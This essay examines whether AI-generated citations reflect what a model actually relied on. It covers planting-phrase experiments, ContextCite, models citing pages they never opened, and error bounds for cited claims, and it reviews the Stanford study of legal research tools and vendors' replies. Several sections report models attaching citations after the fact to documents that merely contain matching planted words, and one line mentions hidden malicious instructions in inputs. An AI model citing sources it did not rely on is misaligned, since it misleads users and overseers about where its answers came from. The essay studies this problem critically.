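Wallat and colleagues tested whether a model cites documents just because they contain the right words. They used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to write cited answers. The questions came from Natural Questions, a set of real user questions with answers in Wikipedia, and the model received five retrieved passages with each question.

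1. The model answered and attached citations to short phrases, such as "Emperor penguin" in an answer about the biggest penguin.
2. The researchers copied one of these phrases to the end of a different document, without any context.
3. The model answered again with the doctored document in its input, and the researchers checked whether it now cited that document for the phrase.

They took a citation to a text with a stray "Emperor penguin" at the end as a sign of post-rationalization, because those two words give no evidence about penguins.

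| Document that received the phrase | How often the model cited it |
|---|---|
| A random document | 12% |
| A document the model had judged relevant but not cited | 57% |
| A document the model had cited for something else | 55% |

The model repeated the original phrase in only 63% to 70% of the second runs, and the percentages appear to cover only those runs.

The middle row shows how often the model took the most effective kind of bait. The abstract reports it as "up to 57% of the citations", which makes it sound as if more than half of the model's ordinary citations were post-rationalized. *The Deterministic Horizon* generalizes the figure further, to "current attributed RAG systems", although the experiment tested only one model.

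The test also doesn't show where the answers came from. The document the model had first cited was still in its input, so it may have read "Emperor penguin" there both times. Command R+ can also attach several citations to one phrase, so it may often have cited the doctored document alongside the original. The result is good evidence that matching words strongly influence what Command R+ cites, but it doesn't show how many of the model's claims came from memory.

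### A control for the planting test

*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, September 2026) repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller open-weight model. The researchers required exactly one citation per sentence, so a citation to the doctored passage had to replace the original. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. The researchers then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary instead.

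They also added a control, which measures how often the model cites the passage when nobody has planted anything in it:

> attributable rate = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | no words planted)

The second term must be zero for a relevant passage that the model had not cited. Deleting the planted words restores the original input, and the researchers had set the model to give the same output for the same input, so it would again not cite the passage. For a random passage, they had to measure the term, and they found 17 citations in 7,625 runs.

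The control matters most for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. If a citation anywhere in the answer counts, the citation rate before planting words is 100%, because the researchers chose these passages for being cited. After planting, the rate is 79% to 90%, which would look like a success without the control but is actually a drop. If only a citation on the matching sentence counts, the rate before planting is almost zero, and planting raises it by 11 to 20 percentage points.

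The earlier 57% still holds, provided that Command R+ also gives consistent answers, because it comes from relevant passages that the model had not cited. The 55% is less certain because it depends on which citations were counted. Wallat and colleagues say they checked whether the model cited the doctored document for the planted phrase, which would put the control for the 55% close to zero too. If their program also counted citations elsewhere in the answer, the 55% would mean very little.

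The table gives the attributable rates for relevant, previously uncited passages. The last three columns cover search agents that other researchers trained from the same Qwen model.

| Dataset | Qwen2.5-7B | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
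| RAGTruth (other web pages) | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

Khan and Bhuyan summarize Qwen's results as about one citation in seven on the Wikipedia-based questions. Pooling the three datasets gives 145 of 1,123 citations, closer to one in eight.

The control subtracts nothing here, so it can't explain why these rates are so much lower than 57%. Part of the gap arises because Khan and Bhuyan also counted runs in which the model reworded its claim. Counted that way, the rate for Command R+ would be at least 36%. The rule of one citation per sentence probably lowered Qwen's rate too, and the models are very different. Qwen's rate also varied fivefold between datasets, so a figure from one dataset shouldn't be quoted as a property of the model.

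Khan and Bhuyan also raise a more charitable interpretation of these citations. The prompt told the model to answer only from the passages, and the passage did contain the words once they had been planted. They didn't check by hand how often this explanation holds. It seems weak in the Heath Ledger case, where a broken-off phrase after a cartoon plot doesn't show who was in the film.

The three agents had been trained by reinforcement learning, which rewarded them mainly for correct final answers. None of them was reliably better than the original model. R-Search was 3 points worse on RAGTruth, the only difference that was statistically significant. The study could reliably detect changes of about 7 points, so it may have missed a small improvement. It also gave the agents five fixed passages instead of letting them search, which may have affected their behaviour. Search-R1, for example,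 declined to answer 42% of the Natural Questions items, compared with 30% for the original model.

The lack of improvement makes sense because training did not penalize these agents for wrong citations. Khan and Bhuyan suggest penalizing a model whenever its citation follows planted words. But they always put those words at the end of a passage, so a model trained that way might only learn to give less weight to the ends of passages.

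### How one model decides to cite

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, argue that inputs and outputs alone can't show whether a citation is faithful, so they looked inside a model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They gave it each question twice, once with a relevant document ("Kampala is the capital of Uganda") and once with an irrelevant one. Then they copied internal values from one run into the other, a technique called activation patching. After each copy, they measured *L*, the strength of the model's preference for opening a citation bracket over ending the sentence:

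> score = (*L* after copying − *L* with the irrelevant document) / (*L* with the relevant document − *L* with the irrelevant document)

The score measured how much copying values from the relevant run into the irrelevant one restored the preference for citing, with 0 meaning no effect and 1 meaning full restoration.

An early part of the process matched the name "Uganda" in the document with "Uganda" in the question. The values at the point where the model produces its answer mattered less than the researchers had expected. They concluded that the model may determine, in parallel, the answer and whether to cite. Consistent with this, amplifying the components they had identified restored more than 90% of missing citations, with almost no effect on whether the answers were correct.

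The paper tested a small model on one-fact questions, usually with one document to cite or not cite. Citation may work differently when a model chooses among twenty web pages. The paper's argument about inputs and outputs is also too strong if it includes experiments, since a tester can remove or alter the document to find out whether the claim depends on it. Looking inside the model is more useful for finding out why it cited the document.

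### Removing sentences at random

In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) developed a method for finding which sentences in a model's input led to a statement. MIT's *Citation tool offers a new approach to trustworthy AI-generated content* (2024) illustrates the method with an assistant that reads a Wikipedia article and answers that cacti have spines as a defence against herbivores. If the model used the sentence "Spines provide protection from herbivores", removing that sentence should make the answer much less likely.

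Testing every sentence separately would take one run per sentence. ContextCite instead removes a random half or so of the sentences at a time. For an input of *d* sentences, a list *v* records a 1 for each sentence kept and a 0 for each one removed. The model then gives the probability *f*(*v*) that it would produce the original answer from what is left. The method converts this into log-odds, which unlike probabilities have no upper or lower limit:

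> *g*(*v*) = ln[*f*(*v*) / (1 − *f*(*v*))]

It then approximates *g* by adding up one weight for each sentence kept:

> *g*(*v*) ≈ *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*_d *v*_d

The fitting procedure, LASSO, finds the weights that minimize the squared errors plus a penalty of λ(|*w*₁| + … + |*w*_d|). The penalty pushes most weights to exactly zero, which suits the problem because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. A weight of 3 means including the sentence multiplies the odds of the answer by about 20, enough to raise a probability of 50% to 95%.

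Thirty-two random removals were enough for an article of 98 sentences. The number needed grows mainly with how many sentences matter and only slowly with the length of the text. In a separate test, the researchers hid malicious instructions in the input, and ContextCite ranked them as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

The sum assumes that each sentence has a separate effect, which fails when two sentences contain the same information. Suppose the county's register and its tourism page both give the headroom at Mill Lane as 3.2 metres. The model gives that answer with a probability of 95% if one or both sentences are present and 5% if neither is. The log-odds are then 2.94 or −2.94, and the best fit without the penalty gives each sentence a weight of 2.94. These weights predict that removing one of the two sentences would lower the probability from 99% to 81%, when it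 would actually stay at 95%. Removing sentences one at a time would be even more misleading, because neither removal would have any effect and both sentences would seem irrelevant. Cohen-Wang and colleagues advise setting aside the results of a few random removals to test how well the weights predict them.

Sentences can also depend on each other for their meaning. One of the paper's examples is "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the second sentence, "he" refers to John. If removing a sentence changes the answer, the cause may be the new meaning of the remaining text.

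A similar problem occurs within the answer. If the model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old," ContextCite may find no source for the age, because it calculates the probability of the second sentence with the first already in place, and the birth year is enough to work out the age.

ContextCite can give a low weight to a sentence that fully supports the claim when the model could have made the claim without it. The low weight is correct as a measure of reliance, but it may confuse a user who expects a list of evidence.

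### Pages the model never opened

A log of what the system did is sometimes enough to rule out reliance on a page. In August 2026, researchers asked GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. It ran one search, got 18 results and opened none of them. It answered yes and cited an article on PayPal's website, but Enrique Lores had taken over in March. Luna may have relied on the short extract from the article in the search results, but it can't have relied on the rest of the article.

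*Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, October 2026) examined answers about 225 facts that had changed since the models' training. Luna, using its ordinary web search, answered without opening a page 53.6% of the time. When the researchers gave Luna and six open-weight set-ups identical search results, the share of answers given without opening a page ranged from 2.6% to 76%. Of these answers, 6.4% were outdated, compared with 1.3% of answers that cited a page the model had opened.

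That comparison alone doesn't show that opening pages helps, because the questions may have differed in difficulty. An experiment with 50 claims about athletes who had changed clubs is more convincing. When Google's gemma-4-31b had to search, it accepted the outdated claim 14 times, and it never opened a page in those cases. It made no such mistakes when the researchers put the right page into the prompt. The much smaller qwen3-8b improved less, from 16 errors in 49 to 8 in 49.

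Part of the remaining problem seems to arise inside the model. In qwen3-8b's failures, the new club ranked ahead of the old one during the later stages of processing, but the old one overtook it at the end. The page had evidently influenced the model without changing its answer. Training may not be the only cause of these failures, because the prompts in this part of the study also stated the old club as a fact.

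Walters and colleagues call a citation "unfaithful" when the cited page contradicts the answer, which is a failure of support. In 27 of the 33 cases where models gave an outdated answer to a question that asked for sources, the cited page contradicted the answer. A good verifier that read the page could therefore have caught most of these errors without testing whether the model relied on it.

The study also found that the models relied strongly on search results as a whole. Their accuracy at judging whether claims were true was 27 to 42 percentage points higher with search.

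### Who needs to know about reliance

A reader who only wants to know whether a claim has backing can reasonably ignore how the citation was produced. In *On Synthesizing Data for Context Attribution in Question Answering*, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to find supporting sentences for existing answers. Twelve people then judged whether answers were correct according to a given text.

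| What the text showed | Average time per answer | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|
| No highlights | 172 seconds | 84.1% |
| Sentences highlighted by the trained model | 149 seconds | 86.4% |
| Sentences highlighted by an untrained model | 163 seconds | 77.3% |

Evidence attached afterwards seems to have helped these readers, and poor highlights may have been worse than none. With only twelve people, the differences in accuracy could easily be due to chance.

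Wallat and colleagues think, though, that reliance also matters to readers when support is hard to judge, and there is some indirect evidence for this. Llama-3-8B was better at recognizing its own wrong answers when it was given only the sentences ContextCite had picked out than when it was given the whole text. But a shorter text may be easier to check. None of these experiments compares the accuracy of ordinary citations the model relied on with that of citations it attached afterwards, so it remains unknown whether post-rationalized citations are wrong more often.

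Reliance matters much more to someone who has to predict what the system will do when its documents change. The hospital can test this by changing the dose in a copy of the guideline, asking the question again and counting how often the answer changes to match. It should include facts the model already knows, because the model's memory will then conflict with the edited document. It should also test superseded guidelines and planted text, since an assistant that follows every document will follow these too.

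## What may be claimed for a system whose citations pass

Suppose a hospital has run these tests on its assistant and wants to tell its doctors how much to rely on a passing citation. The pass rate alone isn't enough, because whether a claim is true also depends on whether the guideline was right and whether it still holds. If the hospital can estimate all three, it can combine them.

### Combining the failure rates

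A claim that passes the citation check is "well founded" if the cited source actually supports it, was correct when written, and is still correct, which means the claim is true.

Assume that 89% of passing citations are supported, 95% of the cited sources were right and 92% still hold. The first figure is the one worked out earlier for the verifier AttrScore on a hypothetical set of citations. The other two are invented. If the three kinds of failure are independent, so that one tells us nothing about the others, then:

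> P(well founded) = 0.89 × 0.95 × 0.92 ≈ 0.78

Independence is doubtful. A neglected web page may be both mistaken and out of date, while a long official report may be right more often but harder for a model to read. Without the assumption, the worst case is that the failures never coincide, so that each spoils a different set of claims:

> P(well founded) ≥ 1 − (0.11 + 0.05 + 0.08) = 0.76

In the best case, the wrong and outdated sources are all cited for claims that were unsupported anyway, and the probability is 0.89. The true probability is therefore between 0.76 and 0.89, however the two kinds of error depend on each other. The lower end is the developer's bound from earlier, with *u* at 0.11 and *w* at most 0.13.

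Seo and colleagues offer some evidence on independence, but only for support, suitability and purpose. They found that 0.42% of citations failed on all three, exactly the rate that independence predicts, and concluded that the three fail independently. Their other figures fit that conclusion less well. By subtraction, about 6.6% of citations failed on both support and suitability, whereas independence predicts 8.3%. The rate of triple failures can match the prediction even when the rates for pairs don't, and none of these figures measure whether a source is right or current.

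Dependence between claims makes little difference for a single claim but matters much more for a whole answer. If an answer makes ten claims and each is well founded with probability 0.78, independently of the others, the chance that all ten are well founded is 0.78¹⁰, or about 0.08. If all ten come from one guideline, they may all be right or all be wrong together, and the chance could be as high as 0.78. It could also be zero, if the failures were spread so that every answer had at least one. In all these cases, an answer has on average 2.2 claims that are not well founded.

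A better verifier helps less than one might hope. In the earlier example, 97% of the citations that the strict verifier passed were supported. At that rate, the probability that any one claim is well founded is 0.85, and the probability that all ten are is 0.19. To raise the probability for all ten to 0.90, the hospital would need each of the three rates to be about 99.65%.

### Why the result bounds truth only from below

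A claim can fail this test and still be true. The assistant may remember the right dose of paracetamol and cite a page that doesn't mention it, or an outdated guideline may give a dose that nobody has changed. Let *g* be the share of claims that are not well founded but happen to be true. Then:

> P(true) = 0.78 + 0.22*g*

| Value of *g* | One claim is true | All ten are true |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.78 | 0.08 |
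| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.31 |
| 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.63 |

The 8% is the chance that the evidence behind a whole ten-claim answer is sound. It would therefore be wrong to tell the doctors that only 8% of these answers are correct. The share of correct answers may be much higher, because a claim can be true even when the evidence cited for it is unsound.

A citation check can't measure *g*, which depends mostly on what the model knows without the sources. For a capable model, *g* is probably high on questions about settled facts and low on questions about recent changes, which are the ones a hospital most wants its guidelines to answer. To estimate *g*, someone has to check independently whether the claims are true.

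### What each public claim needs

Companies publish short claims and rarely publish a calculation like this. The same pass rate can be the basis for a modest claim or an extravagant one. The table lists five common claims, the test each one needs and what a reader must know to interpret it.

| Public claim | Test it needs | What to state beside it |
|---|---|---|
| "Every link works" | Fetch each address and confirm that it leads to the cited document | Date of the test; how the program counted paywalls and blocked pages |
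| "Every quotation is verbatim" | Match each quotation against a saved copy of the source | Date of the copy; which differences the program ignored; share of statements with a quotation |
| "95% of citations are supported" | Have people, or a verifier tested against people, judge a random sample | Verifier and its error rates; length of passage it read; collection; date; share of statements cited |
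| "Sources are current" | Compare each source with a record of replacements, withdrawals and overrulings | Which record; which sources it covers; date of the comparison |
| "Answers are correct" | Have qualified people grade whole answers against answers established independently | Who chose the questions; how refusals and partial answers counted; product version and date |

The third claim needs the most context, because changing the verifier alone can make the measured share of unsupported citations several times higher. Goo and colleagues add that taking a majority vote among several verifiers doesn't solve the problem, since the result still depends on their thresholds and still isn't checked against human judgment.

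The share of statements with citations is the easiest detail to leave out, but it matters because a system can raise its support rate by citing only its safest statements. If a system cites 70% of its statements and the citations support 95% of those, the check has found support for about two thirds of what the system wrote.

For the hospital, an adequate version of the third claim might read like this, with invented figures:

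> In September 2026, two pharmacists read 400 citations drawn at random from the assistant's answers, with the full guideline open each time. They judged that the guideline supported the assistant's statement in 380 cases. The assistant cited a guideline for 70% of its factual statements. We did not test the other 30%, or whether the guidelines were right.

This is longer than "95% supported", but a doctor can work out what it covers. With a sample of 400, the true rate could plausibly be from 92% to 97%.

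A citation check cannot show that an answer is complete, because omitted material has no citation to check. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) describes how LexisNexis, a legal publisher, markets a tool that surveys the laws of all fifty American states and says it lowers the risk of missing a relevant provision. Testing this claim requires searching for the relevant laws separately and counting how many the tool found.

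### "Hallucination-free" legal research

Legal research tools are a good case for comparing claims with tests. They search vetted collections, their customers must cite sources, and two companies, LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, have long dominated the American market. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) collected the promises vendors made when they first added language models.

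LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" from its Lexis+ AI. Casetext wrote that its CoCounsel "does not make up facts" because it answered from reliable sources or not at all. Thomson Reuters wrote that checks in its Westlaw service kept answers "grounded in good law". Read literally, the first promise is about provenance, the second about support and the third about currency. A lawyer could easily have taken all three to mean that the answers were right.

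The companies made this worse by using the word "hallucination" in different ways. One Thomson Reuters executive seemed to mean only invented cases and laws, while another meant any plausible response that was completely false.

#### The Stanford test

Magesh and colleagues, most of them at Stanford University, wrote 202 legal questions and registered them publicly before the test so that they couldn't choose ones the tools were known to fail. Eighty were general research questions, 70 concerned a particular jurisdiction or a change in the law, and 30 asked for simple facts about cases. The other 22 rested on a false premise. One of these asked for a case showing that a pedestrian can be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight that would otherwise have reached someone's solar panels.

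People with legal training graded each response as *correct* if it was factually right and relevant. A correct response was *grounded* if its main statements cited legal authority that applied to the question, *misgrounded* if the cited source didn't support them or didn't apply, and *ungrounded* if they had no citation. For example, the statement "The Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage" is correct. It is grounded if it cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which established that right, but misgrounded if it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning.

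This use of "grounded" is stricter than the common one in computer science, where an answer only has to follow the supplied document. Here, a tool that accurately followed a case from the wrong state would fail, so the grade combines support with parts of suitability and currency.

The researchers then combined the grades into three categories. A response was accurate if it was both correct and grounded, and hallucinated if it was either incorrect or misgrounded. Refusals and ungrounded responses counted as incomplete. The table gives the results from the journal version, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025).

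| Tool, tested March to May 2024 | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | about 20% | 62% | 17% |

Lexis+ AI, Ask Practical Law AI and Westlaw all hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did without a search tool. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated in 17% of their responses, but Ask Practical Law AI gave many more incomplete responses. Among complete responses, the rate was about 21% for Lexis+ AI, about 45% for Ask Practical Law AI and about 44% for Westlaw. A fourth person regraded 48 responses and agreed with the original grade for 85% of them, so the figures also include some grading error.

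Lexis+ AI could fail in many of these ways without breaking LexisNexis' promise about links. When asked for notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, it linked to *Luther v. Locke*, a real case in which another judge wrote the opinion. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool could link to *Brown v. Board of Education* in response to every question and still meet the promise. They also mention a report that Lexis+ AI had cited cases from 2025 before that year began, so LexisNexis may not have kept even this narrow promise.

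In a trial question outside the main results, Lexis+ AI gave an abortion standard that the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. It cited a later case that described the old standard. That case was still good law, and the citator showed a positive symbol beside it. A check of the cited case's status would have passed, because the standard came from an earlier decision, and that was the one overruled.

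Westlaw had a different problem with overruled cases, sometimes stating a rule from one without citing anything. The researchers suspect that the system added citations after writing the text and left out any case that its citator had flagged. If so, the filter removed the warning but left the outdated rule in the answer. A checker that reads only cited statements would have skipped that rule, and the share of current citations would have made the answer look better than it was.

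#### The vendors' replies

LexisNexis replied on its website in *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* that its promise was "not perfection, but that all linked legal citations are hallucination-free". Its chief product officer told Legal Dive, a trade publication, that "linked" meant a user could review the reference through a hyperlink, and that the company's own data suggested a much lower rate of hallucination. The reply also repeats, almost word for word, the promise that Magesh and colleagues quote, but with "authority-backed" in place of "hallucination-free" in that sentence. By May 2025, LexisNexis (2025) was describing its citations as "real, verifiable, and linked to primary legal sources", which is close to a claim a program could test.

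Thomson Reuters first objected that the researchers had tested the wrong product. They had put questions about cases and statutes to Ask Practical Law AI, which searches only practice guides, according to a statement in LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024). The objection was fair, but the company had refused the researchers access to the right product three times. It gave them access after the first results came out, and that product hallucinated about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI.

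Thomson Reuters' second reply was a post on its blog by Mike Dahn, the head of product management for Westlaw, who put the tool's accuracy at approximately 90% in internal testing. Two lawyers graded each answer to hundreds of real questions, and a more senior lawyer settled disagreements. Dahn suggested that the Stanford questions included types that customers rarely ask. The post does not include the questions, the grades or a breakdown of errors. Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024) compared the 90% with Stanford's figure of 42%.

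Both figures could have been reported honestly. Stanford's figure excludes correct answers with no citation or a bad one, and Thomson Reuters doesn't explain how its graders treated those. Counting every incomplete response as accurate would raise Stanford's figure only to 67%, so the rest of the gap must come from misgrounded answers, the choice of questions or the grading. Unusual questions are not a very convincing explanation, because the tools were most accurate on questions with a false premise and less accurate on the kinds that resemble lawyers' everyday work. But only Thomson Reuters knows what its customers ask, so no one can settle the matter unless it publishes a sample of their questions.

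In a 2024 post, *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?*, Dahn recommends the word "errors" over "hallucinations", because people often use the latter only for fabrications, and customers care just as much about a real case that is wrong for the question. He considers a bad reference in a correct answer fairly harmless, since anyone who reads the case will notice. Magesh and colleagues think such errors may be more dangerous than invented cases, because they are harder to spot. Both assume that a lawyer has to read the case carefully to notice the error, but they disagree about how many lawyers will.

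Dahn also writes that even with an error rate of 1%, "100% of answers need to be checked", because nothing shows which answer is wrong. That is a much weaker claim than those made in the marketing of 2023.

#### Later tests

The Stanford percentages describe older products. LexisNexis released a second version of its tool soon after the test, and the study included neither the company's newer assistant, Protégé, nor the version of CoCounsel that Thomson Reuters released in August 2025, as LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* points out. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) observes that evaluations of legal AI appear slowly while the products change quickly, and that each evaluation measures particular tools on a different task. Researchers still cite the old range because they have no newer one, as *Commit or Abstain?* did in October 2026.

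The closest thing to a successor is Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025). The benchmarking company asked three specialist legal tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), ChatGPT with web search, and practising lawyers about 200 research questions from large law firms. The lawyers could use anything except generative AI. Vals AI collected the answers in July 2025. At least two lawyers or law librarians graded each answer without knowing who or what had written it, and they scored the substance separately from the sources.

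The legal tools averaged 80% on accuracy, the same as ChatGPT, but scored six points higher on citations. A buyer who compared only accuracy would have missed this reason to pay for a legal database. These scores are shares of the available points, so 80% doesn't mean that four answers in five were fully correct. The lawyers scored 69% overall, compared with 74% to 78% for the AI tools, partly because their short answers left out details that earned points under the marking scheme.

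One question asked for a survey of all fifty states. ChatGPT and the lawyers both answered it correctly and completely, but cited only a few public sources instead of the laws themselves. The Wilgarten answer had the opposite problem, with a real citation but a false claim.

The test can't update Stanford's figures, because it included no product from LexisNexis or Thomson Reuters. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* pointed out their absence. Vendors took part by choice and could withdraw before publication, and at least one participant is a Vals AI customer. Thomson Reuters has since described its own benchmark, CoCoBench, in Alexander (2026), *Why Legal AI Needs a New Standard*. A vendor can use its own benchmark to improve a product, but outsiders need to see the questions and the grading before they can rely on the score.

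Court records show that the errors have continued. In April 2026, a federal appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with CoCounsel, according to beSpacific's *“Hallucinations” by West and Lexis AI?*. Such cases show that errors can reach a court filing, but not how often.

*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) proposes a standard that would have shown much sooner that the vendors' answers fell short of their promises. For each important claim, an evaluator would ask whether the cited authority permits the claim, given the jurisdiction, the date, the court, the stage of the case and the status of the source. The evaluator would also consider authority that the answer left out. A promise of reliable legal answers needs this test, though it takes far more work than following a link.

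### What readers do with citations

Dahn's defence of imperfect tools depends on readers opening the sources. Seo and colleagues write that users rarely do, though they take this from earlier work and did not measure it.

Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026), in *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, observed sixteen academic researchers, from doctoral students to faculty, who have strong reason to check AI responses. Each spent half an hour thinking aloud while working on a task they had already planned to do with an AI tool. They did not know that the study was about checking. Participants checked some responses and left others unverified, and the observers identified seven factors that influenced the choice.

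The tools often made checking harder. ChatGPT and Perplexity listed more sources than their text referred to, so a reader couldn't tell what the extra ones were for. ChatGPT sometimes put links in the text, sometimes gave a list, and sometimes did both or neither. None of the participants who used Gemini tried its button for double-checking a response. A study of sixteen volunteers can't establish how often people in general open citations, and the researchers chose tasks that gave some opportunity to verify. But if academics skip checks on their own research, a developer shouldn't assume that casual users will catch what a verifier misses.

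Lawyers have a professional duty to check, but some still don't. *Commit or Abstain?* describes a federal case from October 2026 in which the person who wrote several filings admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

Citations may also make people trust an answer more than they should. In the COVID-19 experiment by Rahman and colleagues, advisers who could cite sources persuaded many judges to abandon a correct answer, but the judges may have been swayed by the arguments rather than the citations. Isolating the effect of citations requires showing different people the same answer with relevant citations, irrelevant ones or none. Rahman and colleagues did not do this, so their result can't show whether an irrelevant citation raises trust.

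The evidence that citations help the people who use them is stronger. In Khan and colleagues' study, human judges did better with verified quotations from a single adviser than with no help, even though the adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time. Well-chosen highlights also seemed to help the readers in Radevski and colleagues' small trial.

A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) described asking the Westlaw and Lexis tools questions such as whether Missouri recognizes temporary insanity as a defence. The answers sounded reasonable and cited real cases, but those cases often didn't support the answers. The citations gave the lawyer a way to discover this, which uncited answers would not have.

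This benefit depends on how many sources a reader opens. With the assumed support rate of 89% and independent failures, about 69% of answers with ten passing citations contain at least one that is unsupported. A reader who opens three at random and judges them perfectly will find an unsupported one in only about 30% of these answers. Longer answers take more work to check because they contain more statements to verify. Westlaw's averaged 350 words in the Stanford test, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI.

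A reader who opens every cited source still can't remove all the risk, because a source can support a claim and yet be mistaken or out of date. If the reader discards every unsupported claim, each remaining claim is well founded with probability 0.95 × 0.92, or about 0.87, under the same assumptions. The probability that ten such claims are all well founded is 0.26, compared with 0.08 without any reading. Dahn concedes that reviewing the cited sources doesn't always reveal a wrong answer, and he tells lawyers to run a citator and search further as well.
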